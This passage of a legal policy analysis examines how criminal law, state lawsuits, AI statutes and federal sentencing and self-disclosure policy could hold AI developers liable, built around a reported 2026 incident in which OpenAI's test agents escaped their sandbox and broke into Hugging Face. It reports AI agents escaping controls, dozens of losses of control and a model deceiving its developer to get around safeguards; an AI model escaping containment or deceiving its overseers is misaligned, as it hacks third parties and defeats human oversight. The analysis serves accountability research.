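Criminal law fits better where a human at the developer commits the prohibited act. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to the federal government. Suppose an agency asks a developer whether its test environment is cut off from the internet, and a manager says it is, although she has read a report of AI agents getting out of it. Prosecutors would need to prove only what she knew about her own company's systems, and the company would normally be liable too.

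False statements to investors can amount to securities fraud or wire fraud. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed the app's purchases, when workers in the Philippines were doing most of them by hand. The same laws could apply to an executive who told investors that a model had passed safety tests that nobody had run. Saniger's case concerned a product's abilities, and prosecutors have not yet brought a comparable case over a developer's safety claims.

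A developer could also be prosecuted for destroying evidence, as Arthur Andersen was. On August 4, fifteen state attorneys general formally told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face break-in, including any notes an agent had left on escaping the company's controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). An employee who deleted such records to obstruct a federal investigation could commit a serious crime even if the original incident was not a crime.

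If a model's actions killed someone, prosecutors might not need to prove that anyone intended harm. Involuntary manslaughter, for example, requires criminal negligence, a gross departure from ordinary care. In 2020 the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty to 84 counts of the offense after its equipment started a wildfire, and its criminal fine was only about $3.5 million. A developer that released a dangerous model after ignoring its own test results could conceivably face a similar charge.

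Laws against false statements punish a developer for misdescribing its safety work, but a developer can reduce its risk of punishment by saying less. These laws are therefore more useful to a government that wants better safety practice when another law requires developers to describe what they do.

### The states' lawsuits and investigations

California brought the most direct case over Hugging Face. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two bodies of state law. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights a community shares, which here would include the safe use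 of internet-connected computers. Neither requires California to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew its agents were inside Hugging Face.

The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public with its assurances that it ran such tests under strict control and constant supervision. California alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and continued despite having evidence that its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control that it acknowledged to investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

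No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that followed the incident. California complains that those publications were most of what it received in response to its subpoenas. It says OpenAI sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. A prosecutor deciding on leniency would probably also ask whether OpenAI had disclosed more than it published, since a company can publish a great deal about one incident and still withhold records of the others.

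California wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices, remove the danger, return money it obtained improperly and surrender profits from the violations. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. But California courts have also counted violations by how often a misleading message reached the public. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties under the Unfair Competition Law and a related false advertising statute against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. OpenAI's exposure is therefore likely to be much greater for what it told the public than for the incidents themselves.

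Other states are at an earlier stage. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Delaware's Department of Justice has served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. Delaware and California had both made a bargain with OpenAI in October 2025 that allowed it to restructure its business. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had secured concessions that ensured "safety will be prioritized". The bargain resembled a settlement with compliance terms, but it didn't include a suspended charge. About a year later, Bonta was suing OpenAI over its safety practices.

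On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI over a different set of harms, in a ten-count complaint that also seeks to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims of deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence, and that OpenAI falsely assured users it was safe. Eight more attorneys general sued over similar harms on October 14, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). These cases give OpenAI a reason to make its chatbot safer for the public, but they would do little to make the company contain an internal research model. Florida's claim against Altman could matter more widely, because executives can't leave a penalty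 to shareholders if they have to pay it themselves.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could also act. Some experts Johnson interviewed suggested that it treat unauthorized hacking by AI agents as such a practice. Under its general powers, the Commission usually cannot fine a company for a first violation, but it can obtain an order that sets out what the company must do, then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

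### Laws written for advanced AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it.

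The break-in at Hugging Face was apparently not a covered incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but not the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The second point is arguable. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, except in a test designed to produce that behavior, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. But the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the state might find difficult to prove.

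The duty to follow a published framework is more promising for compliance credit. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework violates this duty even if no one has been hurt, so a developer whose compliance program exists only on paper risks liability. But a developer can limit that risk by promising little or using vague terms. Also, the heading of California's complaint against OpenAI names two laws, and SB 53 is not one of them.

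New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It sets similar duties to publish safety information and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. The state's attorney general will be able to sue developers that fail to report or make false statements.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Those with the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine them on August 2, 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that regulators will have to interpret the reporting duty in light of the law's purpose, or similar incidents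 will go unreported. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and it is uncertain how far the Act applies to models that are not on the market.

### What Washington has proposed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, adds commitments but no penalties. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The government is due to have minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by January 31, 2027. The Accord could still create liability indirectly. A company might commit a crime if it knowingly gave federal officials a false account of its audits, and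 it might be deceiving consumers if it advertised its membership while ignoring the terms.

Congress is considering three main proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the penalty for weak safety work could be a delayed launch.

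The SAFE AI Act would do the most to close the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, regardless of what their staff knew, and would put government evaluators inside the companies. The evaluators could improve detection. In the scanner maker's example, better detection did more than a higher fine to make monitoring worthwhile. But the Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

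### How the penalties compare with revenue

| Law | Largest penalty | Main difficulty in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | For an organization, $500,000 per felony, or twice the gain or loss if that is larger | Proving intentional access |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation by each defendant, besides restitution and surrendered profits | Proving deception or unfairness, and counting violations |
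| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The incident probably fell outside the reporting duty |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The attack came before the power to fine |

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, and it has probably grown since. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which OpenAI takes in about every 26 minutes at that rate. The maximum for a first violation of the RAISE Act is the same. The European ceiling for a company with $20 billion in turnover would be $600 million, or eleven days of revenue.

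These amounts limit what compliance credit can achieve. Suppose a developer would have to spend $10 million a year to monitor its agents properly, and would commit one violation of SB 53 if it didn't. Even if the state were certain to discover the violation and gave full credit for monitoring, the developer would save at most $1 million. The fines alone would justify the spending only if the developer expected more than ten such violations a year without it. Under the European ceiling, the same spending would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a maximum fine by just two percentage points.

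Court orders could matter more than fines. If a judge forbade OpenAI to test its most capable models until it could contain them, the company might fall behind its competitors, and it would lose more if its next model were more valuable. California could also settle its suit through a judgment that required particular safety measures and set further penalties for violations. This would give the state much of what prosecutors obtain from a DPA, without having to prove a crime.

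Large technology companies have some experience with criminal settlements. In 2011 Google, now one of the leading AI developers, signed a non-prosecution agreement and forfeited $500 million over Canadian pharmacies' advertisements to American customers. Prosecutors had evidence that Google employees knew about the illegal advertising. They would need similar evidence about an AI developer's staff, or a new law that did not require proof of knowledge, before they had a serious charge they could offer to suspend.

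## How much a compliance program reduces a fine at sentencing

Under Chapter Eight of the federal sentencing guidelines, an effective compliance program takes three points off a convicted company's culpability score, which usually cuts the fine by 30% to 60% if the company has earned no other reduction. Very few companies have ever received this credit, but prosecutors also use the formula in negotiations, and regulators and companies have copied the chapter's description of a good program.

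### From the base fine to the fine range

Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), the judge starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: the company's gain from the offense, the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and a table amount that rises with the seriousness of the offense. The table runs from $8,500 to $150 million for offenses committed between November 2015 and October 2026. For later offenses, the Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) replace it with one that runs from $10,000 to $200 million, to keep up with inflation.

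The judge then works out the culpability score.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 5 |
| Managers took part in the offense, condoned it or were willfully ignorant of it | +1 to +5, depending on their seniority and the company's size |
| Similar misconduct in the past ten years | +1, or +2 if it was in the past five |
| Breach of a court order or of probation | +1 or +2 |
| Obstruction of justice | +3 |
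| Effective compliance program at the time of the offense | −3 |
| Prompt self-reporting, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | −5 |
| Full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility, without self-reporting | −2 |
| Acceptance of responsibility only | −1 |

A company can receive only one of the last three reductions, but it can combine that one with the program credit.

Each score has a minimum and a maximum multiplier. At a score of 5, the fine is between one and two times the base fine. Each point above or below 5 raises or lowers the minimum multiplier by 0.2 and the maximum by 0.4. The multipliers are 2 and 4 for any score of 10 or more, and 0.05 and 0.2 for any score of zero or less.

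Suppose a company has 6,000 employees, a base fine of $100 million and a director who took part in the offense. At a company this large, the director's involvement adds five points, which brings the score to 10 and the fine to between $200 million and $400 million. The table below shows how the two main credits would change this range, and the ranges for companies that start from lower scores.

| Score before credits | No credit | Program credit (−3) | Reporting, cooperation and acceptance (−5) | Both (−8) |
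|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200m–$400m | $140m–$280m | $100m–$200m | $40m–$80m |
| 7 | $140m–$280m | $80m–$160m | $40m–$80m | $5m–$20m |
| 5 | $100m–$200m | $40m–$80m | $5m–$20m | $5m–$20m |

The program credit alone cuts the fine by 30% at a score of 10, 43% at 7 and 60% at 5. The discount therefore depends heavily on who was involved in the offense and how large the company is, which Arlen and Kraakman criticized. A company that starts at 5 and reports its own offense already has the lowest possible fine range, so the program credit adds almost nothing. The judge may consider a score below zero, but only when choosing a fine within that range.

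Eastman (2010), in *Revising the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines to Eliminate the Focus on Compliance Programs*, writes that companies with effective programs can reduce their fines by up to 95%. A reduction that large requires taking at least five points off the company's culpability score, which a compliance program cannot do alone.

For the scanner maker in the earlier examples, monitoring payments was worthwhile only if the credit exceeded 70%. Its regional sales manager counts as having substantial authority, which adds two points at any company with 50 or more employees and brings the score to 7. The program credit would then cut the fine by 43%, which is too little. If the company also reported the bribe, cooperated and accepted responsibility, the total reduction would be at least 93%. On these numbers, the company has a reason under the guidelines to monitor only if it intends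 to report what it finds.

### Limits on the discount

After choosing a fine within the range, the judge must add any gain from the offense that the company has not otherwise paid back, so a compliance program does not let a company keep the proceeds of a crime.

A compliance program can also fail to reduce the fine when the range lies above the legal maximum. Suppose a court convicts an AI developer on one count of breaking into a computer, and the break-in caused $1 million in losses. The maximum fine is twice the loss, or $2 million. If the base fine is $5 million and the score is 7, the range starts at $7 million, so the judge imposes the $2 million maximum. Credit for a compliance program would lower the bottom of the range to $4 million, but the fine would still be $2 million.

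Many crimes fall outside the formula, including environmental offenses and most food and drug offenses. Among the crimes an AI developer might commit, the formula covers fraud on investors and computer intrusion, but not destroying evidence or causing a death through criminal negligence. For crimes outside the formula, the judge sets a fine under general sentencing law, with no fixed credit for a compliance program. Even where the formula applies, judges have not had to follow it since the Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *United States v. Booker*. Eastman explains that they must still calculate the range and justify any departure from it.

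### What counts as an effective program

The U.S. Sentencing Commission requires a company to exercise due diligence in preventing and detecting crime, and to promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct and respect for the law. Under section 8B2.1 of the guidelines, the company must at least:

1. set standards and internal controls that can reasonably be expected to reduce crime;
2. have a board that understands and oversees the program, a senior executive who is responsible for it, and people who run it day to day with adequate resources and direct access to the board;
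3. make reasonable efforts to keep anyone it knows, or should know, to have broken the law out of positions of substantial authority;
4. train its directors, managers and employees and, where appropriate, its agents;
5. monitor and audit for crime, evaluate the program periodically, and give staff a way to report concerns without fear of retaliation;
6. reward people for following the program, and discipline those who commit crimes or fail to take reasonable steps to prevent them;
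7. respond to any crime it discovers and change the program to prevent another.

The company must also periodically assess which crimes it is most likely to commit and adjust all seven elements accordingly. If its salespeople can set their own prices, for instance, it needs controls against price-fixing. Small companies can do all this informally, by training employees in staff meetings instead of courses and having a manager walk around to monitor their work.

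A single offense does not prove that a program was ineffective, but repeated similar misconduct casts doubt on its effectiveness. Failure to follow industry practice or applicable regulations also weighs against the company. Much of this detail dates from 2004. That year, according to Grilli and colleagues, the Commission moved the criteria from its commentary into a separate guideline, specified boards' duties, extended training to the company's top leaders and added the requirement about culture.

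An AI developer could run most of its safety work through a structure like this. But the Commission defines a compliance program as one designed to prevent and detect criminal conduct, by which it means crimes for which the company itself would be liable. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would therefore earn credit only if it also helped keep the developer from committing a crime. Regulation could make safety work affect sentencing indirectly. If a law such as California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published safety framework, a judge could count a failure to follow it against the developer's compliance program.

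### What disqualifies a company

Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's rules, a company loses the credit for its compliance program if it learns of an offense and unreasonably delays telling the authorities. It may take a reasonable time to investigate first, and it does not have to report if it reasonably concludes that no offense took place.

Senior involvement in an offense can raise a company's score and also block the credit that would lower it. The company can't get the credit if a director or top executive, the head of a unit with 200 or more employees, or anyone responsible for the compliance program took part in the offense, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it. If the person was a less senior manager with substantial authority, such as the scanner maker's regional sales manager, the judge presumes that the program was ineffective unless the company shows otherwise. At companies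 with fewer than 200 employees, the involvement of senior people leads to the same presumption instead of an automatic bar.

"Willfully ignorant" here covers anyone who knew of circumstances that would have led a reasonable person to investigate, but did not do so. A research director who ignored repeated alerts that AI agents were leaving their sandbox might not meet the stricter criminal test of willful blindness, but the developer could still lose its program credit because the director failed to investigate.

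Since November 2010, a company can keep the credit despite senior involvement if it meets four conditions:

- The people who run the program report directly to the board or one of its committees.
- The program detected the offense before anyone outside the company discovered it or was reasonably likely to.
- The company promptly reported the offense to the authorities.
- Nobody who runs the program took part in the offense, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it.

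Compliance staff count as reporting directly only if they have express authority to speak to the board in person, promptly about any possible crime and at least once a year about how the program is working. This is one of the few rules in the guidelines that reward a particular company structure, and an AI developer could easily give the head of its safety team the same authority.

In the $100 million example, the director's involvement would normally bar the program credit. To qualify under the exception, the company must have found the offense first and reported it promptly, which would also meet most of the requirements for the five-point credit. Most companies that qualified would therefore get both credits, for a fine range of $40 million to $80 million. The range for the program credit alone, $140 million to $280 million, would apply mainly to a company that reported its own director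 and then refused to cooperate or accept responsibility.

### Eleven companies in thirty years

Of the 4,946 organizations sentenced in fiscal years 1992 to 2021, 11 received credit for a compliance program. Grilli and colleagues report that judges applied the fine formula to only 2,421 of the 4,946, partly because many had committed offenses it doesn't cover and others could not pay. Only those 2,421 could have received the credit, and about one in 220 did, which is still rare but more common than the one in 450 among all sentenced organizations.

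Six of the 11 had fewer than 50 employees, and seven had points added because managers were involved in the offense or tolerated it. None of the 11 had self-reported the offense. The 2010 exception depends on prompt reporting, so probably none of them used it.

Among sentenced organizations whose records show whether they had a compliance program, the Commission found that 89.6% had none. Grilli and colleagues take this to suggest that lacking an effective program may contribute to prosecution, but the figures cannot show that because they exclude companies that weren't prosecuted. Of the organizations sentenced, 70.4% had fewer than 50 employees, and businesses of that size seldom have formal compliance programs. If 2% of companies that small and 30% of larger ones had a program, and programs made no difference to whether a company was prosecuted, about 90% of the organizations sentenced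 would still have none.

Prosecutors' leniency toward companies with good programs could also explain the pattern, since the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* notes that the data leave out deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements. If so, companies without a program are more likely to be convicted only because prosecutors are harder on them, and the pattern would not show whether programs prevent crime.

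The most recent year in the review does not fit the Commission's suggestion well. The share of sentenced organizations with a program stayed below 20% until fiscal year 2018 but was 58% in 2021, so companies with programs were being convicted too by then. However, only 90 organizations were sentenced that year, and programs had probably become more common among companies in general.

Across the thirty years, 398 organizations had some kind of program, but only 11 received credit for it. Paper compliance may explain part of this gap, but some of the 398 had committed offenses outside the formula, and others may have lost the credit because of who was involved in the offense. Among organizations sentenced under the formula, 58.3% had points added because managers took part in the offense or tolerated it. Court records describe the programs too briefly to show how many were any good.

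Credit for self-reporting is nearly as rare. Only 1.5% of organizations sentenced under the formula received the five-point reduction for it, while 54.6% received two points for cooperating and accepting responsibility. For the company with a score of 10, those two points would lower the range by 20%, to between $160 million and $320 million. The 1.5% figure is a poor guide to whether reporting an offense helps a company, since companies that report early may never be sentenced.

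Later figures look much the same. The U.S. Sentencing Commission counted 402 more sentenced organizations in fiscal years 2022 to 2025, for a total of 5,348 since 1992. In 2025 judges applied the formula to 36 of 110 organizations. The Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* shows that one of the 36 received the program credit and none received the credit for self-reporting. But 19% of the organizations sentenced that year had 1,000 or more employees, compared with 6.4% over the first thirty years. As more large companies are sentenced, company size becomes a weaker explanation for the missing credits, and prosecutors' earlier decisions look like the more important reason.

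### The growth of the compliance profession

Grilli and colleagues argue that the guidelines had their greatest effect outside the courtroom. They write that the number of organizations with compliance and ethics departments rose sharply right after 1991, and they credit the guidelines with helping to create the job of chief compliance officer. They also cite official labor statistics showing that the number of compliance officers in the United States grew from 198,000 in 2011 to 291,000 in 2021.

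The labor statistics are weak evidence for this. They begin twenty years after the guidelines took effect, and they count people who check eligibility for licenses and permits as well as staff who look for crime inside companies. Companies might also have hired many of these people without the guidelines, because Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of Enron. The Commission was also reviewing its own work.

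The Commission has a better case when it points to the officials who adopted its criteria. Grilli and colleagues note that the Environmental Protection Agency drew on them in a 1995 policy on waiving or reducing penalties, and that the health department's inspector general used them as a model for health care companies from 1998. The Justice Department made compliance programs a factor in charging decisions in 1999. A change proposed in 2007 led to a requirement that federal contractors adopt codes of business ethics. In 2010, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission modeled its penalty system on the guidelines, including the base penalty, culpability score and multipliers.

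Corporate law gave directors a more personal reason to care about compliance. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, a Delaware court considered whether directors could be liable for failing to pay attention to what their company was doing. It held that they have a duty to see that the company has adequate information and reporting systems, and said that any rational director acting in good faith would take the sentencing guidelines into account. The threat of personal liability may influence directors more than a smaller fine, which benefits shareholders.

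A company therefore had several reasons to build the kind of program the guidelines describe, even if it never expected to be sentenced. The guidelines probably shaped compliance departments more than any other document did, though it is much less clear how many of those departments would exist without the guidelines.

Grilli and colleagues say the evidence suggests that compliance programs improve companies' behavior. Eastman argues that sentencing credits for compliance programs and cooperation do little to prevent or uncover corporate crime, and proposes abolishing both and leaving more to judges' discretion. Abolishing the program credit would have directly changed at most 11 sentences in thirty years. But 85.2% of organizations sentenced under the formula received some reduction for cooperation or acceptance of responsibility, so abolishing those credits would have affected far more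 sentences.

For AI developers, the written standard may matter more than the discount. If a government defined an effective safety program as precisely as section 8B2.1 defines a compliance program, regulators, customers and courts could start asking for one. Developers would then probably hire the people and write the procedures that the definition required. The number of compliance officers shows that companies will take these steps, but it doesn't show whether those officers can stop a sale, or whether safety staff at an AI developer could stop a release.

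## When prosecutors decline to charge or defer prosecution

Most of the leniency available to a large company comes from prosecutors. Since March 10, 2026, all federal prosecutors have followed a single policy for corporate crime, except in antitrust cases, which have their own leniency program. Under the policy, the Department of Justice commits not to charge a company that reports its own offense, cooperates and fixes what went wrong, unless there are aggravating facts. The company need not have had a good compliance program at the time of the offense. A program helps mainly by enabling the company to find the offense early enough to report it.

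WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) finds the department-wide policy almost identical to one that the Department's Criminal Division adopted in May 2025. The new policy replaced the separate policies of other divisions and of the 93 US attorneys' offices. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan had announced one of these just two weeks earlier, on February 24. It offered companies that reported financial crimes a conditional promise, within two to three weeks, that they would not be charged. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) says it was unclear whether that offer would survive.

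### What a company must do to avoid charges

A company's report counts as voluntary self-disclosure only if it meets these conditions:

- The company reports in good faith to a part of the Department that handles criminal cases.
- The Department does not already know about the misconduct.
- The company had no existing duty to report it to the Department.
- There is no imminent threat that the misconduct will come out or that the government will investigate.
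- The company reports reasonably promptly after learning of the misconduct.

An exception applies when a whistleblowing employee complains to both the company and the Department. The company can still qualify if it reports as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days after it received the complaint.

An AI developer could easily fail these conditions by reporting an incident only to California or New York, whose AI laws may require such reports. A report made only to a state or a regulator generally does not qualify, and federal prosecutors may soon hear of the incident from someone else. To qualify, the developer would have to tell federal prosecutors at about the same time as the state, probably before it understood what had happened. The May 2025 text of the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* encourages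 companies to report before they finish investigating.

To cooperate fully, a company must hand over all relevant facts that legal privilege does not protect, including facts about everyone involved, however senior. It must also offer evidence that prosecutors have not asked for, preserve documents, make employees available for interviews and, if asked, delay its own interviews so that they don't interfere with the government's. Prosecutors start from zero credit and add to it each time the company does something useful.

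To show that it has put things right, the company must analyze and address the root causes of the offense, discipline those responsible and their supervisors, and keep proper business records, including messages sent on apps that delete them. It must also have an effective compliance program by this stage. The Department of Justice looks at the program's resources, the experience and independence of its staff, their access to the board, their pay and promotion, and whether the company tests the program.

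A company loses the promise of no charges if there are aggravating facts about the seriousness of the offense, how egregious or widespread the misconduct was within the company, the severity of the harm, or the company's record. A conviction or settlement in the past five years counts against the company, as does an older one for similar misconduct. Prosecutors may still decline to charge after weighing these facts against the company's report, cooperation and reforms.

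Davis Polk points out that the list of aggravating factors no longer includes the involvement of senior executives. The sentencing guidelines still count it heavily against a company, but the change removes a reason for a board to stay silent when its investigators find that the chief executive knew about the offense.

For AI developers, the severity of the harm may matter most. A developer that reported a criminal break-in by its agents before they did much damage could expect a declination, while one that reported after a catastrophe would depend on prosecutors' discretion. This gives developers a reason to report early failures, if those failures are crimes. On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on judging compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI (which the administration calls "Super Intelligence"). *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*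 (Smalley, 2026) reports that, under the guidance, detection that leads to timely repairs and self-reporting is strong evidence that a program works, but unplanned behavior by an AI system does not in itself make a company criminally liable. A developer that believes this applies to its own incident gains little from a promise not to charge it. A federal declination also does not bind the states, and those that are suing AI companies could use the developer's report.

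### Three possible outcomes

The Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies* sets out what companies can expect in three situations. The last row of the table shows how the discounts apply to a company with a base fine of $100 million. Cooperation and acceptance of responsibility reduce the company's culpability score from 7 to 5, so its fine range starts at $100 million.

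| | Full self-disclosure | "Near miss" | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Companies that report, cooperate and remediate, with no aggravating facts | Companies that cooperate and remediate, but whose good-faith report fell short or whose case has aggravating facts | Everyone else |
| Outcome | Declination | NPA, unless the aggravating facts are particularly egregious or there are several | Prosecutors decide; may be an NPA, a DPA or a guilty plea |
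| Length of agreement | None | Less than three years | Prosecutors decide |
| Corporate monitor | No | No | Prosecutors decide |
| Reduction from the low end of the fine range | No fine | 50% to 75% | At most 50% |
| Fine in the example | $0 | $25m–$50m | $50m or more |

A company that receives a declination must still give up its profits from the offense and compensate victims. In the earlier model, it gets a 100% credit on the fine, so the fine never discourages it from reporting. But if it reports each bribe it finds, it also has little financial reason to stay out of a corrupt market, as Arlen and Kraakman warned about full releases.

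The biggest change from May 2025 is to the near-miss discount, which used to be a fixed 75%. If the company in the example stayed silent, was caught and then cooperated, it might pay $75 million after the 25% discount common in past settlements. Under the old rule, a near-miss report would have cost it $25 million for certain, so reporting made sense if the chance of discovery was above one in three. If it now expects only the 50% discount, reporting costs $50 million and makes sense only if that chance is above two in three. WilmerHale also warns that a company may not want to give up a good legal defense for a near-miss settlement over conduct prosecutors might never have discovered.

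The change lets prosecutors give a company that repairs its controls thoroughly a better discount than one that does the minimum. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* expects companies to argue over where in the range they belong. The policy also treats past offenses more strictly and requires companies to report promptly within the 120 days, where before they only had to meet the deadline. Prosecutors must explain in each settlement how they arrived at the credit for cooperation, and the policy encourages them to tell a company early whether it qualifies for a declination.

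The Department announced its first near-miss agreement in October 2026, with Extreme Networks, a maker of networking equipment. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) reports that the company's Russian subsidiary filled 11 orders for a weapons manufacturer with a sanctioned owner, and that the subsidiary's employees allegedly hid the customer's identity from the company's compliance staff. A whistleblower raised concerns in April 2022. The company investigated, but went to prosecutors only in October, days before a journalist published the story. It agreed to pay a fine of about $488,000 and forfeit the same amount. The Treasury Department separately collected a $1.5 million penalty.

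The agreement with Extreme Networks lasts three years, although the policy calls for a shorter term. Four months earlier, prosecutors had declined to charge the engineering company Bosch after it reported while its internal investigation was still under way. The difference in outcomes should encourage other companies to report sooner. But Extreme Networks reported more than three years before the policy existed, so its case is not evidence that the policy persuades companies to come forward.

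The Department makes few such settlements public. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) counted 74 corporate criminal resolutions in 2025, down from 104 the year before. Eight were DPAs, six were NPAs, and the rest were declinations and guilty pleas. Only six of the 74 cited voluntary disclosure. The companies paid $4.4 billion in total, of which $3.1 billion came from guilty pleas. Since 2022, every settlement with criminal penalties and forfeiture of $1 billion or more has included a guilty plea.

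### What a deferred prosecution agreement contains

Gibson Dunn notes that the Department has no standard form for these agreements, but most DPAs have similar terms. The company gives up its rights to a grand jury indictment and a speedy trial. It accepts a statement of facts, often many pages long, that describes what its employees did, and promises that nobody speaking for the company will contradict the statement in public. If the case goes to trial, prosecutors can use the statement as evidence.

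The agreement then sets out the penalty, usually with the guideline calculation and any discount. An attachment lists the features that the company's compliance program must have, such as a risk assessment, training, a confidential reporting channel and checks on business partners. These lists resemble section 8B2.1 of the sentencing guidelines and often vary little between companies. The company reports on its progress, usually once a year, to prosecutors or a corporate monitor. In many recent agreements, the chief executive and the chief compliance officer must certify near the end of the agreement's term that the program is reasonably designed to prevent further offenses. They can be held personally liable if they knowingly lie.

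Most agreements last about three years. Prosecutors can usually extend them by up to a year or end them early. They also decide whether the company has broken the agreement, typically in their "sole discretion", after giving the company written notice and a chance to respond. The agreement protects only the company, so prosecutors can still charge its employees.

### How prosecutors set the discount in practice

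Haugh and McCartney studied more than ten years of deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements in foreign bribery cases. In four out of five cases, the company paid less than the low end of its guideline range, usually with a discount of about 25%. Some companies paid less than they had gained from the offense. The size of the discount did not depend on the culpability score, the company's size or the credit it received for cooperating. Haugh and McCartney conclude that the 25% discount, which they call a "haircut", has become a habit within the Justice Department.

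Written policy probably explains part of this pattern. From 2016 until January 2023, the Department's rules for foreign bribery cases capped the discount at 25% for companies that cooperated fully and fixed their problems but had not reported the offense themselves. Many companies may have received the largest discount prosecutors could give. If so, prosecutors still gave the maximum to companies that had behaved very differently.

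Fines still vary under a uniform discount, because the culpability score affects the range from which prosecutors subtract it. But a uniform discount gives a company no reason to do more than the minimum. If a thorough overhaul of its controls and a superficial one both earn 25%, the company saves money by choosing the superficial one. An AI developer that expected equal credit for a new testing team and a new testing manual would likewise save money by choosing the manual.

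Companies also get large discounts outside bribery cases. Kaleb Byars, a law professor at Mercer University, examined the 39 corporate DPAs signed from 2021 to 2024 and found that 67% set a fine below the guideline range (Corporate Crime Reporter, *Kaleb Byars on the Case for Judicial Review of Deferred Prosecution Agreements*). The most common discount was 25% off the low end of the range, 40% was not unusual, and one company received 82%. Judges, by comparison, go below the range in about a third of cases.

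Byars takes this as evidence that prosecutors are too generous, but companies that get a DPA have often cooperated more than those sentenced by judges, and might have received lower fines in court as well. However, the guidelines already subtract points for cooperation before prosecutors apply their discount, so a company can get credit twice for the same help.

### How much power judges have

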